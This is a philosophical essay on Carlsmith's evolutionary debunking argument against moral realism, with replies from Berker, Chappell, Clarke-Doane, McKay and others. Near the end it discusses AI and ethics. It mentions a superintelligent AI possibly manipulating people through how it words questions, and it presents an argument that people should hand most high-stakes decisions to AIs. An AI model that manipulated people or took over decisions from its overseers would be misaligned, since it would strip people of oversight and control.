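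Berker thinks it is a mistake to ask how lucky we were to find the truth among all the conceivable alternatives. We can also conceive of many ways causation might work, so if having many alternatives were enough to undermine our beliefs, we would lose our knowledge of ordinary objects too. This objection is serious for any version of Carlsmith's argument that relies on counting possible normative truths, but it is weaker against his comparison between Rosie and the realist, which depends on what each has learned about the origins of her attitudes.

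Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how ethics differs from perception, or of why the luck Rosie needs is worse than the luck of not having flat-earthers for parents. He would worry a lot in Rosie's position, but he doesn't worry at all that the world is five minutes old. He sees no need to suspend judgment until someone explains the difference, but a realist who doesn't share his reaction may be unconvinced.

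Berker adds that anti-realism would not solve the problem, because Street's constructivism also rests on normative intuitions. Street has to persuade people that a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torture could have a conclusive reason to torture others for fun. Someone whose surest ethical belief is that this is false has no reason to accept her view. But Mogensen points out that constructivists still have an advantage, since they can expect coherent normative beliefs to be true.

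### Chappell on causes and reasons

In the blog post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell considers the principle that people should give up a belief if they learn that its causes were insensitive to the truth and they have no independent grounds for thinking it reliable. He applies the principle to itself. The principle is an abstract philosophical claim that people can consistently deny, and whether it is true makes no causal difference to the world. So, by its own standard, nobody should believe it.

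In the comments, a reader describes meeting a man who was sure that the world was about to end because he had seen it in a vision. The reader suggests that the belief would be discredited if the man had been on meth at the time. Chappell answers that the drug is irrelevant, because we should already think it very unlikely that the world will end tomorrow, and visions of that sort are not good evidence that it will. He thinks we should judge a belief by the person's reasons for it, not by its causes. For morality, he thinks the most that anyone can reasonably demand is an explanation of our reliability that takes some moral truths for granted.

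But whether visions are good evidence seems to depend on what causes them. If visions usually came from contact with the future, the man's vision would be a reason to believe him. Whether Rosie's intuitions are evidence also depends on what produced them.

Carlsmith avoids the simplest charge of self-refutation because he argues from cases rather than from a general principle, but a version of the charge still applies. The claim that Rosie has no good reason to trust her attitudes is itself normative, since it is about what she has reason to believe. We therefore can't know it if we can't know any normative facts.

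Street accepts that reasons for belief also depend on our attitudes. In a course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, Berker (2011) examines Street's example of Ben, who thinks that only amusing considerations are reasons to believe there is life on the moon. Street says that Ben doesn't have a belief about the moon, because believing something involves caring about evidence. Berker replies that Ben could still have an ordinary, mistaken belief about what counts as a reason. An anti-realist who follows Street can keep Carlsmith's argument, but she must accept that the force of evidence also depends on our attitudes. Some realists will find this less plausible than the claim that we know pain is bad.

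### Cheap realism

Timothy Williamson's 2025 book *Good as Usual* makes realism sound much less demanding. Clarke-Doane (2026) reports in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that Williamson thinks normative claims often express mind-independent truths, many of which we know. This realism demands little because Williamson thinks properties are so plentiful that any normative predicate corresponds to one. Two communities with different attitudes could use "good" for different properties, and both could speak truly. Their attitudes would affect only which property the word refers to.

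Cheap realism would make the match between beliefs and facts much less surprising. If Ed's office contains an envelope for every possible scoring rule, and by "the envelope" Rosie means the one that best fits her attitudes, she can be fairly sure that it favours helium. But it is unclear why she should follow that envelope rather than one that favours oxygen.

Clarke-Doane accepts that realism is easy to establish but raises a similar question. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. There is another property, which he calls "ought-twin", by whose standard we should let the five die. Someone could know both facts and still have to decide which standard to follow. Some realists answer that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought-twin" does, one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund. If one community's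 word "tasty" picked out foods containing a particular chemical element, that would not show that its members had better taste.

This objection is about how to act, not what we can know, and Clarke-Doane thinks it applies to every view on which normative judgments state facts. It also shows that cheap realism gives up something many realists wanted, a single set of facts that settles how everyone should live. The problem of knowledge is hardest for realists who believe in such a set.

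### Is mathematics in the same position?

Realists often compare ethics with mathematics. On the usual view, numbers are outside space and time and cause nothing, but hardly anyone doubts that there is no largest prime number. If Rosie's case gave us reason to doubt this too, we might reasonably suspect a mistake in Carlsmith's argument.

Carlsmith thinks people believe that there is no largest prime partly because there isn't one, even if this fact doesn't cause their belief. He would worry if he learned that he believed it only because Merkel associated it with peach strudel. So he thinks mathematical knowledge is safe if mathematical facts help explain what people believe. A realist about numbers who denied this would have Rosie's problem. He takes the same view of logic and of claims about what is possible. He expects some important differences between these subjects and ethics but doesn't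 try to say what they are.

One possible difference between mathematics and ethics is that mathematical claims can be proved. If you multiply the primes on any finite list, such as 2, 3 and 5, and add 1, the result (here 31) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Anyone who follows this proof can see why there is no largest prime. No comparable proof shows from logic alone that pain is bad. But mathematical proofs depend on axioms, and the realist can ask how we know those.

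Another possible difference is that false beliefs about arithmetic can be dangerous. Someone who sees two lions enter a cave and one leave, and concludes that the cave is empty, may get eaten. The realist can reply that the danger comes from the lion rather than from any fact about numbers, and that advanced number theory has little to do with survival. Still, bad arithmetic would have given our ancestors false beliefs about lions, whereas on Street's adaptive link account, moral beliefs helped them whether or not those beliefs were true.

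The comparison may also fail because mathematicians can treat conflicting theories as true of different things. Some philosophers think there are so many mathematical objects that every consistent theory describes some of them. Euclid's geometry is then true of one kind of space, and a geometry without parallel lines is true of another. On this view, mathematicians can find truths by checking that their theories are consistent, without any influence from the objects. If realists say the same about ethics, every consistent set of moral rules is true of some normative facts, and realists still have to explain how we could know which set to follow. A mathematician can accept both geometries, but someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five can't follow both a rule that requires it and a rule that forbids it.

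## What would realism have to predict, and how should people and AI systems form values?

Carlsmith thinks non-naturalist realists can escape Rosie's ignorance only by giving up explanatory inertness and accepting that normative facts help explain what people believe. He concludes that the best version of their view is rational intuitionism, which holds that the mind can recognise normative truths, so that people sometimes believe them because they are true. Critics have long dismissed rational intuitionism as obscure, since nobody can say how this recognition works.

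Carlsmith suspects that most realists still want normative facts to influence our minds. Moral philosophers often talk about "recognising" a reason, much as someone recognises that her partner is grumpy, and they treat their intuitions as glimpses of something outside themselves. This is hard to make sense of if the facts don't influence anyone's mind.

### Explaining beliefs without causing them

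An intuitionist can accept that normative facts have no causal effects and still say that the badness of pain helps to explain why people believe pain is bad, just as the absence of a largest prime might help to explain what mathematicians believe. But she has to say what kind of explanation this is. The arrangement of some atoms explains why there is a chair because the chair is nothing more than those atoms, but a belief that pain is bad doesn't consist of the badness of pain. The intuitionist needs something between that kind of explanation and ordinary causation, and Carlsmith isn't sure that anything in between would be good enough.

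One candidate is intellectual perception, which Cutter discusses in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*. If a person can perceive a moral fact directly, the fact is part of her perception and so helps to explain the belief she bases on it. But she could still be lucky to be able to perceive it. Perhaps people can perceive that free-riding is wrong only if they already tend to resent free-riders, and evolution gave them that tendency for reasons unrelated to ethics. Cutter compares this to guessing the combination of a vault and reading the documents inside. The documents explain the guesser's beliefs about them, but she was very lucky to get in.

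Carlsmith also doubts that intuitionism gives realists what they wanted. Many of them accepted that normative facts are causally inert because this kept ethics separate from science, so no scientific discovery could threaten ethics. But if normative facts help explain what people think and say, anyone predicting human behaviour has to take them into account.

### Appeals to reason

Some realists already seem to use such explanations. Parfit argued that evolution can explain some moral beliefs, such as the belief that incest is wrong, but not why so many people accept the golden rule. Carlsmith reads him as suggesting that people may have accepted the rule because they saw that it was credible in itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution doesn't explain universal benevolence the way it explains more selfish principles, and that universal benevolence is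 therefore better justified.

Even if these philosophers are right about evolution, people might have extended an evolved concern for their relatives to everyone else, or learned the golden rule from a preacher. If causes like these fully explain the belief, its truth played no part in producing it. So they need to bet that scientists will never find a complete natural explanation of any kind. Carlsmith warns that this would leave a "normativity of the gaps", which shrinks whenever science explains more.

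An intuitionist could avoid the bet by saying that both explanations are correct, just as an explanation in terms of neurons and one in terms of desires can both be correct. But then she has to show what the truth of the golden rule adds to an explanation that already seems complete.

In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) argues against William FitzPatrick's view that careful reflection can free people's moral beliefs from evolution's influence. FitzPatrick thinks people who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls do so because they grasp that it is cruel and demeaning, and that this makes it wrong. McKay replies that nobody can start reflecting on whether an act is wrong without some idea of what makes acts wrong, and that this idea ultimately comes from evolved tendencies. He compares the moral thinker to a scientist whose assistants have given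 him inaccurate data. The scientist might be able to correct the data using what he knows from other sources, but McKay thinks the moral thinker has no other source.

A realist could try to start from moral beliefs that evolution didn't favour. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests the belief that all people have equal moral value, because it gives those who hold it no obvious advantage. McKay doubts that this helps, because culture has its own selection pressures. For example, a belief that contraception is immoral can spread because the people who hold it have more children. He also argues that realists face a dilemma. If selection shaped our moral intuitions, they are unlikely to track moral truth, for the reasons Street gave. If it didn't, it is hard to see what else would have made them reliable, since mental capacities usually become reliable through selection.

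Roger Crisp, another realist, holds that evolution gave humans a general capacity to reason, which they then used to recognise normative truths. McKay doesn't object to reasoning itself, only to the intuitions it has to start from in ethics. So the intuitionist has to say that reason can supply those starting points too. McKay's argument shows how much the intuitionist has to assume, though it doesn't prove that reason can't supply them.

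Cutter would avoid McKay's dilemma by giving up the assumption that nature has no purposes. He suggests that the natural world is "ordered to the good", either because God guided evolution so that people would come to know moral truths, or because fundamental laws direct the world towards valuable outcomes. This would explain why our moral beliefs are reliable, but few realists who want to stay close to the scientific picture of the world will accept that nature has purposes.

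### Aliens and the helium AI

If normative facts influence what people believe, there should be some evidence of it. Carlsmith proposes asking whether intelligent aliens would come to share our moral views after enough reflection. For example, would aliens who started out eating their babies eventually see that this is wrong? He also asks whether an AI trained to maximise helium would, if it became intelligent enough, reason its way to maximising happiness instead.

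Carlsmith notes in a later essay that realists want morality to be like maths, where we expect even aliens and "paperclippers" (AIs that care only about making paperclips) to agree with us.

A realist who accepts that we have no access to the normative facts can't predict any such agreement in ethics, because she has to expect whatever a nihilist would expect. If some aliens turn out to share her values, she can call them "substantively rational", but that doesn't explain how they came to be right. No discovery about aliens could count against her view, but she is as ignorant of the normative facts as Rosie is.

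The intuitionist should expect more agreement than natural causes alone would produce. How much more depends on which creatures she thinks can recognise normative truths, and how well. Carlsmith says she should at least have a best guess about this.

An anti-realist expects values to depend on where a creature starts. Aliens who live in groups might well approve of returning favours, since they would have faced some of the same problems as our ancestors. But an anti-realist has no reason to expect baby-eaters to reject eating babies on reflection unless something in their own values already counts against it. The helium AI would probably just get better at making helium. Carlsmith agrees about such cases, and thinks a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would not conclude that happiness is better than paperclips.

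Agreement about returning favours would therefore be weak evidence for realism. It would be much stronger evidence if very different creatures converged on a principle that neither their origins nor their interests favoured. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because an intuitionist could say that the helium AI can't see why pain is bad because it has never felt any. This might be true, but the more minds she excludes for such reasons, the less her view predicts.

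We would have to look at what the AI believes as well as what it does. It might conclude that happiness is better than helium but keep making helium because it doesn't care. It might also learn exactly what humans mean by "good" without accepting any of their values.

### Why agreement among today's AIs is weak evidence

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, notes in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, that current AI models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. He expects AIs trained on human data to pick up many human intuitions. He also proposes comparing different models and trusting the answers they agree on, because minds that reach the truth should agree.

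But we should expect models trained on the same human writing to agree whether or not their judgments reflect any independent truth. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 99% chance that such models would condemn pointless pain if intuitionism is true, and a 98% chance if anti-realism is true. Someone who thought the two views equally likely and then saw the models condemn it should raise her probability for intuitionism from 50% to about 50.3%.

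Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs had never learned what humans value, or if they converged on a conclusion that their training gave them no reason to reach. A clean experiment would be hard to set up, since human values influence so much of what people write.

### Choosing without realism

A realist whose view gives us no access to the normative facts can tell someone who is forming her values that there is a right answer about what to value, but not how to find it. An intuitionist can tell her that careful thought may bring her closer to the truth, and that she should worry if other thoughtful people disagree with her. An anti-realist tells her that no such truth exists apart from what people value or would value.

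Carlsmith doesn't think this last answer leaves people unable to choose. In his earlier essay, he imagines having learned for certain that there are no non-natural normative facts. He and a friend then find a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. The deer wants to be free, and they want that too, so they free it, hurting their hands on the wire, and go home to bandage them. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that nobody else exists to praise or blame them, so that fear of others' opinions doesn't affect their answer. He isn't at a loss in this situation, and he doesn't look for some remaining chance that realism is true.

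Carlsmith adds that people can make terrible mistakes even if realism is false, by failing to understand what they are doing or what they would want if they saw it clearly. He also admits that other people may react differently, and that his own reaction is a fallible guide to what his values assume.

The deer is an easy case because everyone involved wants the same thing. If a passer-by understood the deer's pain perfectly and still didn't care, many anti-realists could not say that he was mistaken by his own standards, and could only oppose him. A realist could say that he was wrong whatever his values were, but she couldn't know this without access to the normative facts.

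### Acting as if realism were true

Some philosophers think realism is probably false but act as if it were true, as the original robot did with its envelope, because they believe nothing matters if realism is false.

Carlsmith tests this wager with an imaginary angel called Martha, who knows whether non-naturalist realism is true. She offers to give you a hundred dollars if it is true, on the condition that she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. If you think realism has a 1% chance of being true, accepting gives you an expected gain of one dollar and a 99% chance that more than a hundred people burn to death. Someone who is certain that nothing matters without realism should accept, and Carlsmith thinks this is a good reason not to think that way.

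Carlsmith objects that it is overconfident to give zero probability to the view that things can matter in a purely natural world. He also argues that even if nihilism is true, no one has a reason to be indifferent, because no one has a reason to do anything. People would still be free to care about the children, and most would.

The wager has strange results even for someone who accepts the first objection. Suppose she assigns a 10% chance to realism, 89% to nihilism, and 1% to the view that things matter in a purely natural world. Martha offers her two buttons. The red button saves one life if realism is true, and the blue button saves ten lives if realism is false. If she ignores nihilism and thinks each life matters equally on the other two views, the buttons are equally good, since 10% of one life and 1% of ten lives are both a tenth of a life. But the blue button has a 90% chance of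 saving ten people, while the red button has a 10% chance of saving one.

Another problem with the wager is that, if realists have no access to the normative facts, assuming that realism is true doesn't tell anyone what is good. For example, Rosie knows that her envelope exists but has no idea whether to make helium.

Lukas Gloor, a writer on moral anti-realism, illustrates a similar problem with a dialogue. Bob has built a safe, superintelligent AI and asks it to do whatever is objectively good. The AI answers that this request has no definite meaning, and offers to work out what Bob would value if he were better informed. Bob refuses, because he doesn't want morality to depend on his own intuitions. When he presses the AI, it gives a 0.2% chance that it is wrong about objective morality in a way that would matter to a well-informed version of him, and Bob wants it to act on that chance.

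The AI warns Bob that it might use most of the universe's resources on something he would find pointless, such as maximising entropy. He could insist that goodness must have something to do with the wellbeing of sentient creatures, but he would then be relying on his own intuitions after all.

Gloor made the AI confident for the sake of the story, so the dialogue isn't evidence that realism is false. He also accepts that the dialogue doesn't refute weaker wagers. Someone could reasonably spend time investigating realism without staking everything on it. Gloor thinks many anti-realists also have good reasons to favour further reflection.

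### Two proposals for AI and philosophy

In January 2026, Carlsmith published *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which gives his own views rather than Anthropic's. He thinks AIs will have to apply human concepts in situations that no human has faced, and that philosophy is partly about extending concepts to new cases. For example, someone might ask whether our existing moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to extend those practices, but people may still care that it is done their way. Teaching an AI ethics could then be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it physics.

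Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do philosophy in ways humans would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability, since a superintelligence would know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case. Getting an AI to reason that way itself is the harder problem.

Manipulation is his main example. A superintelligent AI trying to avoid manipulating people will often have to decide what counts as manipulation, and it may not be able to ask them. If it knows that one wording of the question will lead them to say yes and another no, choosing the wording may itself be manipulative.

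Training the right disposition may be especially hard in ethics, because no experiment shows whether an answer is right. If the human way of doing ethics is only one among many, an AI may be less likely to pick it up by learning to reason well about other subjects. Carlsmith suggests training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning and studying how they change their views when they reflect. He doesn't think we have to settle every deep question first, since an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to know that its developers don't want it to kill everyone.

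Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about finding moral truth. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, develop AIs that can find the right answers to major moral questions. One reason is that humans already know many things they can't directly verify, including some philosophical truths, even though evolution didn't select humans for philosophy. Whatever made this possible could plausibly work in AIs too.

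He also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those AIs on questions whose answers nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail in ethics, where reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. This is close to McKay's objection. An AI could be excellent at physics and forecasting and still have no better access to independent moral facts than Rosie has to her envelope.

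In a companion piece, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that people should eventually let wise, well-tested AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise work out a compromise among the values that people would hold after reflection. If half of humanity would end up with one theory of population ethics, for example, that theory would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament.

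Much of his case doesn't depend on realism. An AI could be kinder than most politicians, reason more carefully and find a better compromise whether or not there are independent moral facts. But his guess that a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world seems to assume that one set of values is correct. So does his advice to follow the AIs' moral discoveries even where they conflict with what we now want. The 60% estimate could still hold on some anti-realist views, if the "right answers" are the ones people would accept after ideal reflection. If people would reach different answers, though, there might be no single set for an AI to find.

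Carlsmith's proposal depends less on whether realism is true. He allows that human-like philosophy might also be objectively correct. An AI could also know the moral truth without being disposed to act on it. But if intuitionism is true and humans are worse than AIs at recognising normative truths, making AIs reason like humans could preserve our mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once we have good evidence that an AI is a skilled philosopher, we could ask it whether there are objective moral truths. It might find a flaw in Carlsmith's argument that nobody has noticed. But if normative facts explain nothing in the natural world, its moral intuitions are no better evidence than ours.
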